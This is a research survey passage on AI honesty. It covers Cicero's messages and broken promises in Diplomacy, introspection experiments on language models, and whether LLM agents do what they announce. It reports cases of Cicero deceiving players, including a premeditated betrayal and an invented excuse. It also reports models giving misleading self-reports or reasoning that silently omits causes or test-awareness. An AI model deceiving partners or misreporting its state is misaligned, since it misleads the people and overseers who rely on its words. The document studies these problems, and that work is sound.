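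The value filter exists because an agent that words its real plan might tell a neighbour which territory it is about to attack. But the filter also tends to make messages less faithful to the plan, because when the planned move is an attack, messages that leave the victim exposed get the highest scores. The correspondence filter still blocks some outright contradictions, but together the two filters favour a vague or friendly message over a warning.

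### How well the messages matched the plan

Meta entered Cicero in an online league for 40 games between August and October 2022, without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing a machine. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Bakhtin and colleagues measured the messages' faithfulness separately, because winning doesn't demonstrate it. Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations. Both were on the research team but did not know which version had generated each message.

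| What the dialogue model receives | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Messages from a model that was not given the plan still fitted it 76% of the time, presumably because many messages, such as a question about how Germany will open, fit almost any plan. The table is therefore better read by counting the messages that clashed with the plan. Giving the model the intent cut these from 21 to 9.

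There is less evidence for the correspondence filter. Brown and colleagues had 1,013 messages from games against people, of which only 20 contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also rejected 24% of the harmless ones. With only 20 cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. It may well be lower than 65%, since they tuned the filter on those same messages.

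These tests compare a message with the plan that produced it, but a partner needs to know about the agent's move, which may come several minutes and several conversations later.

### A promise that stops being true

Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the deadline it plays the latest one. In an invented example, Cicero plays France, and England wants the English Channel left empty. The values are France's expected shares of the final score.

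| Event | Value of staying out | Value of entering | Bonus for staying out | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England asks France to stay out of the Channel | 0.180 | 0.170 | – | Stay out |
| France promises to stay out | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.009 | Stay out |
| Germany offers France a joint attack on England | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.009 | Enter |
| The deadline passes | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.009 | France enters |

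The bonus comes from the λ · log τ(a) term, the only part of the final choice that directly favours keeping a promise. Suppose the imitation network gives a human who had made this promise a 90% chance of staying out and a 5% chance of entering, with or without Germany's offer. Staying out then gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 0.009. Germany's offer makes entering worth 0.020 more, so France enters. If the network instead gave staying out a 99.9% chance and entering 0.1%, the bonus would be about 0.021, barely enough to keep France out.

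France's promise matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, so the correspondence filter would have had no grounds to block it. France's later move makes the promise false, even though Cicero never wrote a sentence that contradicted its plan at the time. A better language model would make no difference, because the message described the plan correctly.

As in the Stag Hunt, an accurate report of a plan helps the listener only if the speaker usually carries it out, so England also needs to know how often Cicero's plans change.

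One remedy is to give the conversation more weight. With λ = 0.01, the bonus in the example would be 0.029 and France would keep its word. But that term rewards whatever a human would probably do, so it would favour betrayal in positions where people usually betray their allies. Another remedy is to tell the partner about the change, as the forerunner of S# did when it switched experts. Cicero could do this too, but the value filter discards this kind of message because a warning would help England defend itself.

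The planner also underestimates the consequences of breaking a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled how dialogue affected the current turn but not how it affected relationships over the rest of the game. The decision therefore did not account for England's future distrust of France.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", citing its design. Cicero bases its messages on the move it intends to make this turn, which they say maximises its honesty, and they accepted the risk that this would reveal its plans. They admit that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted those plans. One of the developers made the stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

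Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, quote that claim and reject it. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than saying what is true. An AI system can meet this definition whether or not it has beliefs or desires. They examine transcripts of Cicero's games and find several kinds of deception.

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with England to keep an area demilitarised, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. Frequent replanning would produce this behaviour. The developers consider the first message honest because it matched Cicero's plan at the time. Park and colleagues hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must also be kept. A partner has good reason to prefer this stricter standard, because England loses territory whether or not the promise was sincere.

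In Park and colleagues' most serious example, Cicero, again playing France, first arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because the plan to betray England came before the promise, so a change of plan can't explain it.

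Cicero's design may explain how this happened. An intent is a list of moves, so it cannot express a conditional promise such as "if anyone invades, I'll defend you". Such a promise also concerns a later turn, for which the imitation network supplies the moves. The planner probably had little control over that sentence, and a dialogue model trained on human Diplomacy produced what a person in France's position might well have written. If so, no part of Cicero set out to deceive England as a human schemer would. But the assurance was still false and useful to France, so the case counts against the claim that Cicero was honest.

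The intent also did not cover what Cicero said in two other cases. When Cicero went offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers knew that the model invented personal details and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to limit this. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when the player asked why, said that it had expected Russia to attack first. This could have been the real reason, since the planner does predict other players' moves. But an intent contains only moves, not the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that intents could not control how Cicero explained its actions. Its answer was therefore a plausible explanation in the same sense as the Frogger rationales.

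Transcripts chosen because they contain betrayals prove that Cicero misled people, but they can't show how often, or whether it did so more than human players do.

### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, collected data on this from 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing the remaining powers. The human players knew that a machine was taking part. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and said whether they thought each message they received was a lie. They also entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation. Cicero's intents already specified its planned moves, so the researchers could compare plans, messages and moves for both the people and Cicero.

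They trained a parser to extract the moves that each message promised or suggested. They counted a *broken commitment* when a player's final orders left out a move the player had committed to. This includes unannounced changes of plan, such as France's in the invented example. They counted a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
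|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to each other. This supports the developers' description of Cicero as "largely honest", at least compared with human players of a game in which betrayal is central.

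The comparison is rough, though. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked the detector, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The ratio between Cicero's rate and people's would still hold if these errors affected both equally, but that is uncertain because Cicero and people write differently. The detector also looks back only one message and recognises only promises of specific moves, so it would miss a false offer of alliance, and perhaps the conditional promise in Park's North Sea example. Finally, the rates are shares of all messages, so if Cicero makes fewer promises per message than people do, it could break just as large a share of its promises.

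Players, however, suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, but only 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since people were bad at spotting lies. Of the 45 lies they admitted telling other people, the recipients caught five, while random suspicion at the same 7.1% rate would have caught about three. Knowing that a machine was playing may have made people warier, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. They also lied to Cicero more often, marking 273 of their own messages to it as lies, or about 5%, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

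Although Cicero kept more of its commitments, people took up its suggestions only about half as often as they took up one another's. It won 20 of the 24 games anyway. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. The best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero may need to talk to each other less than to people, but Cicero seems to have won mainly because it planned well.

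### Llumi

*Language Learning Using Models of Intentionality in Repeated Games with Cheap Talk* (Skaggs, 2022), a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, presents Llumi, an algorithm that learns to speak from data, as Cicero does, but in repeated games, the kind S# was built for. Diplomacy alliances last for a few turns, but players in a repeated game face the same partner throughout, and their past actions bear on what they say.

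Skaggs notes that neural language models typically take only earlier text as input, although much of what matters between two agents never appears in their conversation. If a partner promises to cooperate and then defects without a word, the text is the same as if the partner had kept the promise, so it doesn't show whether the model should produce thanks or a complaint. Llumi therefore combines neural language modelling with *models of intentionality*, which bring in information from outside the conversation. The observer that Mathema and colleagues built for S# illustrates what such a model can contribute, since it inferred a player's strategy from its moves as well as its messages.

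In a user study, Llumi played repeated games with people. Skaggs concludes that it learned, though imperfectly, to produce speech that suited the context, even in games it had not trained on. This last result matters most for comparison with S#, whose designers achieved the same generality by writing the speech around ideas such as fairness and punishment. If a network can learn this generality from examples, designers may not need to write the sentences for every event.

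Speech that suits the context can still fail to match what the agent does next. To find out how far a partner could rely on Llumi, one would have to compare its announcements with its next moves, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did for Cicero.

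## Whether language models can report their own internal states

Cicero's designers kept its planner separate from the network that wrote its messages, so they could compare each message with a recorded plan. An agent built around a single language model usually has no such record, because the same network produces its words and actions, and any plan it has is in its activations. The obvious alternative to searching the activations is to ask the model what it is doing and why.

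A language model asked about its internal state will answer fluently, which makes the answer harder to judge. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often describe what they feel, intend and remember. A model can therefore produce "I wasn't sure, so I checked again" because those words fit the conversation, whether or not anything in the network resembled uncertainty. When S# expressed pleasure, its designers could name the comparison of payoffs that triggered the line. Nobody wrote a trigger for a language model's "I'm frustrated", so researchers have to test whether any particular internal state produces it.

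### What counts as a grounded report

A *self-report* is a language model's statement about its own state, reasoning or dispositions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a self-report to demonstrate introspection. The first two are that the report is accurate and that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The second condition is grounding applied to words about the speaker itself. A model's statement that it is "a transformer-based language model" meets only the first, because the model learned this in training rather than by inspecting itself.

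The state must also influence the report through processes inside the network. A model that has just written three sentences about the sea can infer from them that it is preoccupied with the sea, but so can any reader. Finally, the model must internally register the state and base its report on that, rather than the state just making related words more likely. Suppose someone stimulates the activations for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then produce "love" because the stimulation favours that word. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate this fourth condition.

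For a partner, the first two conditions matter most. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) requires only those two, though it calls accuracy "faithfulness". The third matters when the partner has already read everything the model wrote, because a summary of that text would add nothing. The fourth matters mainly for deciding whether the model is introspecting at all.

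### Concept injection

To test whether a model's reports causally depend on its internal state, an experimenter has to change that state in a known way. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and so had access to their activations. To isolate the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, on some trials, Lindsey added the "dust" pattern to the activations at one layer.

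The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement stops the model from inferring the injection by reading its own words. Over 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor the other publicly released models Lindsey tested claimed to detect one.

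Suppose a listener knows that half the trials contain an injection. A correct "yes" makes the listener almost certain. If we count every other answer as a "no", hearing "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

The model's positive reports are therefore informative, but its denials provide almost no information. Both figures are approximate, because 20% is the rate at the most favourable setting and the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3% even with zero false positives in 100.

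In some failures, the model denied detecting an injected concept even though the injection had changed what it wrote. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At higher injection strengths, the model tended to lose track of the question and talk only about the injected concept.

Lindsey ruled out several simple explanations. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose normal answer was no did not make the model say yes more often. The model might also have claimed a detection just to get a chance to mention the concept, so in one version Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The wording of the question mattered much more. When the prompt didn't explain injection and only asked whether the model was experiencing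 anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

Successful answers also contained details that nobody could check, such as the claim that an injected thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey suspects that these details were embellishments, like those S#'s personas added to real events.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, as a partner would want, but the claim was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

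### What the models detect

In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" were true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the second was true, because the prompt said that the model was obsessed with a concept but nothing was injected into its activations. The study used models with publicly available weights, since outsiders can't inject anything into Claude's activations.

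When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they detected some injections and raised very few false alarms, as in Lindsey's results. But they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to irregularity in general. They don't claim to have shown that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

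Singh and colleagues also describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeds a threshold. They would not count it as introspective, because it could detect injections reliably without representing its own state as such. A partner would still find it useful, as a teacher found Sophie's pauses useful, but it would report only that something was wrong.

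Language models seem to have a similar weakness. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect an anomaly but often make up an answer about which concept caused it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title. Lindsey had seen hints of this with random patterns, which had to be much stronger than concepts to have any effect. Opus 4.1 claimed to notice the random patterns in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no discernible connection to one another.

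A model can sometimes detect an injection that is no longer active when it answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) applied the injection only while Qwen-32B processed the first turn of the conversation. The model still showed signs of detecting it later, so its answer must have drawn on a stored trace of the earlier state.

Smaller models did worse. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal calculations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that a model would lean more towards "yes" in a randomly chosen altered trial than in an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The main set of trials, which used two models of about 7 billion parameters, gave a score of 0.5007.

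The activations nevertheless contained the information, since simple classifiers that read them told altered from unaltered runs 95.8% of the time in one of these models and 75.0% in the other. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered test cases. The ordinary version always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence after an alteration, and that confidence scored 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. This is compatible with Lindsey's positive results, because Lindsey and the researchers who reproduced them used larger models and injected meaningful concepts, whereas Ferrara's methods included scaling or zeroing part of the network.

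### Which states a model can put into words

A possible explanation is that only a small part of a network's activity is in a form that can reach its speech. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that part in Claude. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the network's final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

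J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards.

Here h(t) is the list of activations at position t in the text, and h_final(t′) is the list from which the model chooses its next word at position t′. Gurnee and colleagues used J to calculate, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Because they averaged over many texts, each direction *could* lead to its word in many situations. They call the patterns formed from small sets of these directions the *J-space*.

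They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It was about to say "soccer", but when they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it said "rugby". To test whether other activations could have the same effect, they took patterns for whole concepts, like Lindsey's, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, so they rescaled the parts to equal strength before swapping them.

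| What they exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-space directions for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space parts of the two concept patterns | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

When they blocked the remainder from influencing the J-space at later layers, its effect fell to zero.

The method partly guarantees this result, since it selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The same directions also matter for reasoning, which is more surprising. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still speak fluently and, according to Anthropic's summary, recall simple facts, but it struggled with complex reasoning. If this holds generally, a model's deliberate reasoning uses much the same states that it can report.

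The rest of the model's processing is less accessible. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. It continued correctly, but "past" never appeared in the J-space until they asked when the events took place. The model had used the tense without having it ready to report. An agent might similarly retaliate against a partner consistently without representing punishment in a form it can report.

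Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, although they had not trained this directly. Removing the representations added by the training mostly undid the improvement. This is good evidence that what a model is prepared to say and what it does can share a cause. However, the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it probably misses some states that the model can describe in longer phrases.

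### The same task described differently

In injection experiments, researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) instead kept the situation fixed and changed the language around it. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the models also had to describe their current state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 to 7.

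In half the runs, the models could use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning them to a neutral baseline, but it only output a message saying the reset was complete. In the other half, they could use a plainly described tool for checking the system's status. Each model did ten runs of each kind, and none completed the task in any of them.

A model's next rating was 1.17 points lower on average after it used the false reset, but unchanged on average after it checked the system's status. The drop after the reset ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. In one run, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3, although its submissions were still failing. The full effect remained when Szeider replaced the tool's soothing response with a neutral one, so the tool's description was enough to produce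 it. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress failed to suppress the effect in two of the four.

Some of the drop could come from timing. The description invited models to use the reset when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. But ratings generally rose during the task, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

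The experiment held the task fixed but couldn't do the same for the models' activations, because any new text changes them. Szeider acknowledges that a model might have entered a different internal state after reading that it had been reset, and then reported that state correctly. Even so, a supervisor who read "cautiously optimistic" as a sign of progress would have been wrong, so the ratings were a poor guide to how the work was going.

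### When learned preferences become reportable

For most self-reports, nobody knows the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues created a case where they did by giving a model preferences of their own design. They invented 100 characters, each with five hidden weights for choosing between products. For example, the weights for Gregor Samsa might make him care more about how noisy a washing machine is than about its price. A product's value to a character is

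U = Σ p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i), summed over the five attributes,

where x_i is the product's value for an attribute, such as its noise level, min_i and max_i are the limits of that attribute's range, and p_i is the hidden weight. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose as each character would, but never showed it the weights or trained it to report them.

Afterwards, the researchers inferred the weights the model was using from its choices, then asked the model to state those weights in a separate conversation, where it could not see its earlier choices. The table gives the correlation between the inferred and stated weights at two points in training. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

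| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model thus learned to choose correctly well before it could report the basis for its choices. Tests of its choices alone would have shown little difference between the checkpoints.

Removing the new training layer by layer showed that the later checkpoint relied on layers about five or six steps earlier in the network. Perhaps the preferences had to be stored early enough for the parts that produce words to use them. Another experiment, on the smaller Qwen3-14B, supports this explanation. The model could not report its preferences accurately when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

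They then tried to identify accurate reporters without looking at the reports. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported, and estimated which trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap between the two sets of components averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. In Lowe's agents, too, messages revealed actions because both came from shared layers.

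This test can't yet establish whether an individual model reports accurately, because the two groups' scores overlap. The 32 pairs are also not fully independent. All the accurate reporters started from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so other differences between the checkpoints could have affected the scores.

Two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, made good choices, but their reports tended to point the opposite way. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. To a listener, such a model is much like the consistent liar in the Stag Hunt.

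### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Researchers can also train a model's reports directly, but the model's behaviour may change during training and make the examples out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in this case. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers removed the hint, checked how the model's answer changed, and trained the model to predict the change.

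The examples all described the *original* model. During training, Guo and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

loss = error in the explanations + λ · distance from the original behaviour.

The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The model is therefore trained to report that removing the hint changes its answer to B. By the end of training, it answers B either way, so that report is no longer true. If the model had only memorised its training examples, it would still report that the hint changes its answer.

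On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this match *introspective coupling*. The figure was 82% in a task where the model had to say whether telling a story in the first or third person changed its moral judgement, and 63% in a task about whether the user's stated role affected its refusals.

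Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues suspect that the examples have to remain mostly true of the model while it learns. When they continually rewrote the examples to control what share were true of the current model, coupling appeared at 70% or more and disappeared at 60%. However, another experiment, which varied the learning rate, gave evidence that this share is not the only factor.

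They also copied activations from one question into another. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, which is the pattern the intervention test is meant to detect. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

The model could also explain behaviour it had acquired from other training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, and its explanations of these answers were correct 90.5% of the time. A model that had learned to explain but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted those explanations no better than chance.

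Each of these models learned to answer one narrow kind of question about the effect of a cue. A model may do this by working out what it would answer without the cue, which doesn't require any special monitoring of its own state. That would be enough for many partners, because they want to know what the agent would do if something changed.

### Does a model know more than an observer?

A partner that has watched an agent for a hundred rounds can predict much of what it will do. The agent's report is most valuable if it contains information the partner could not have inferred. Philosophers call a person's special knowledge of their own mind *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching yourself eat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) hypothesizes that a language model can, with suitable prompting, use internal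 information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

One simple test is whether a model can report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues followed up by comparing each model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, because it was judging the style of the text, which any reader could do.

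Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Ji-An's team divided sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only a basic encoding of the input words did at least as well as the model, so the model may not have needed access to its own activations to succeed. When Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

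A stricter test trains two models on the same data about one of them. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other does, it must be using something beyond the data. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) lists Binder's result as negative for experiments with hints, so the finding may depend on the task. In that paper's test, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and the other's. Training improved the predictions considerably, but neither model predicted its own answers better than the other did.

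The results are more favourable when models describe their internal features, which are recurring patterns in their activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama learned to describe its own features from far fewer examples than Qwen needed to describe Llama's. With under 1% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's. Part of the gap may exist because Qwen first has to learn to interpret another network's activations.

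Guo and colleagues think introspective coupling may be a stronger form of privileged access, because the model tracked changes that its training examples didn't describe. This tracking suggests that the model was using its own current state. But they didn't give an outside model up-to-date examples of the changed behaviour, so their experiment can't show that an outside model would have done worse.

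Any advantage of self-report therefore seems to depend on what the model reports and how much the observer has seen. When another model can learn the patterns in a model's behaviour from examples, a self-report may add little. A partner meeting an agent for the first time has no such examples, so it could benefit from a report that would be redundant to a long-time observer.

### Written reasoning

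Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. We can read this text as a self-report of how the model reached its answer, but it can also help produce the answer, as the orders in Hu's strategy game helped produce the agent's actions. Even when the reasoning influences the answer, it can be an incomplete self-report because it can leave out other influences.

Hints are a convenient way to test whether a model reports what caused its answer. If a model answers A with a hint and B without it, the hint changed the answer. Reasoning that supports A using only the subject matter is plausible but omits the hint, which was the decisive cause. Szeider cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a prompt biased models' reasoning. Ferrara makes a stronger claim, that written explanations "systematically misreport the causes of model behavior", although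 models can partly judge whether their answers are correct.

Gurnee and colleagues found omissions in what a model wrote by looking inside the network. In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test, even when it didn't write this. The state was in a form the model could report, but nothing in the task had prompted it to do so.

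A model's final answer can also omit information that appeared in its reasoning. Ferrara cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 did this systematically on politically sensitive topics. A partner who sees only the answer may therefore miss something the model put into words.

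## Whether language-model agents do what they announce

An announcement such as "I'll cooperate" is useful if it helps a partner predict the agent's next move, even if the agent has no insight into its own activations. This is easier to test than introspection, because an experimenter can count how often the announced move matches the actual one.

### Kept announcements and chance

A high count can still mean nothing. Suppose an agent plays 80 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these invented results:

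| | Cooperates | Defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announces "cooperate"** | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| **Announces "defect"** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The agent did what it announced in 64 rounds, or 80%. But it cooperated 90% of the time after either announcement, so its partner learned nothing by listening. If announcements and moves were independent, the expected rate of agreement would be

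P(announces C) · P(plays C) + P(announces D) · P(plays D) = 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80,

which is exactly the observed rate. The agent keeps most of its announcements only because it nearly always says "cooperate" and nearly always cooperates.

A second agent could have the same totals but make all eight of its defections in the ten rounds where it announced defection. It would keep 78 of its 80 announcements, or 97.5%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). It is 0 for the first agent and 0.175 / 0.2 = 0.875 for the second. It is negative for an agent that consistently does the opposite of what it announces, and a partner can use those announcements to predict its actions too.

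Experimenters should make this comparison within one game at a time. If an agent announces and plays "cooperate" in an easy game and "defect" in a hard one, its announcements and moves will agree strongly when the two games are combined. But its partner could have predicted both moves from the payoffs, as Lowe's agents could.

Extracting the announcement from ordinary prose adds another source of error. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the decision in their reasoning with the move they made. A program that looked for phrases like "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it had often picked up an option the model had only considered. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

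Wang's result also shows that these models can reliably carry out a decision they have just stated. But they stated the decision and made the move in the same response, and no partner could read the decision. An agent that announces its decision to another player has time to change its mind before acting and may have a reason to mislead.

### Words, numbers and noise

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of message in 26,880 games. The games were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (where each player would rather the other did the work, but both suffer if neither does) and Harmony (where cooperating is always best). Two copies of the same model played each other, either once or for ten rounds. The prompt gave each copy a cooperative or a selfish personality.

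In one condition the agents wrote freely in English, and in another they sent nothing. In a third, they had to send exactly ten numbers, with no agreed meaning. In a fourth, the model had to output a random sequence of numbers, with no mention of communicating. In a fifth, a random number generator supplied the sequences, which were presented to the agents as the messages they had exchanged.

No condition consistently raised or lowered cooperation. The table shows some of the differences that Buscemi and colleagues tested and found significant, measured as the share of cooperative moves. For repeated games, it covers only the final round.

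| Model | Pair and game | Higher cooperation | Lower cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mixed pair, Stag Hunt, one-shot | No messages: 52% | English: 35%; numbers as messages: 35% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed pair, Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated | English: 53% | All kinds of numbers: 19% |
| Mistral Large | Cooperative pair, Prisoner's Dilemma, one-shot | All other conditions: 95% | Generator's random numbers: 59% |
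| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish pair, Prisoner's Dilemma, one-shot | Numbers as messages: 53% | English: 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Selfish pair, Prisoner's Dilemma, one-shot | All other conditions: 74% | English: 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Selfish pair, Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated | All kinds of numbers: 96% | English: 18% |

Randomly generated numbers carried no information about either player, but they still lowered Mistral's cooperation by 36 percentage points. Extra text in the prompt can change a model's behaviour even when it is uninformative, so comparing an exchange of numbers with silence can't establish that agents are communicating. The random condition helps separate the effect of what agents tell each other from the effect of the added text.

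Buscemi and colleagues therefore also tested whether a player's move depended on *which* numbers it received. For each combination of model, game and personalities, they measured the mutual information between the move and the most frequent number in the message, then shuffled the messages among the games to see how large it would be by chance. The table shows how many combinations had a significant dependence; chance alone would produce about 5%.

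| Source of the numbers | One-shot games | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Model, sending a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Model, asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

This fits with Mistral's reaction to noise. Random numbers shifted its average behaviour, but it didn't matter which ones appeared. In one-shot games, numbers that a model produced without any instruction to communicate were associated with moves as often as deliberate messages were, so the association evidently didn't require an intention to communicate.

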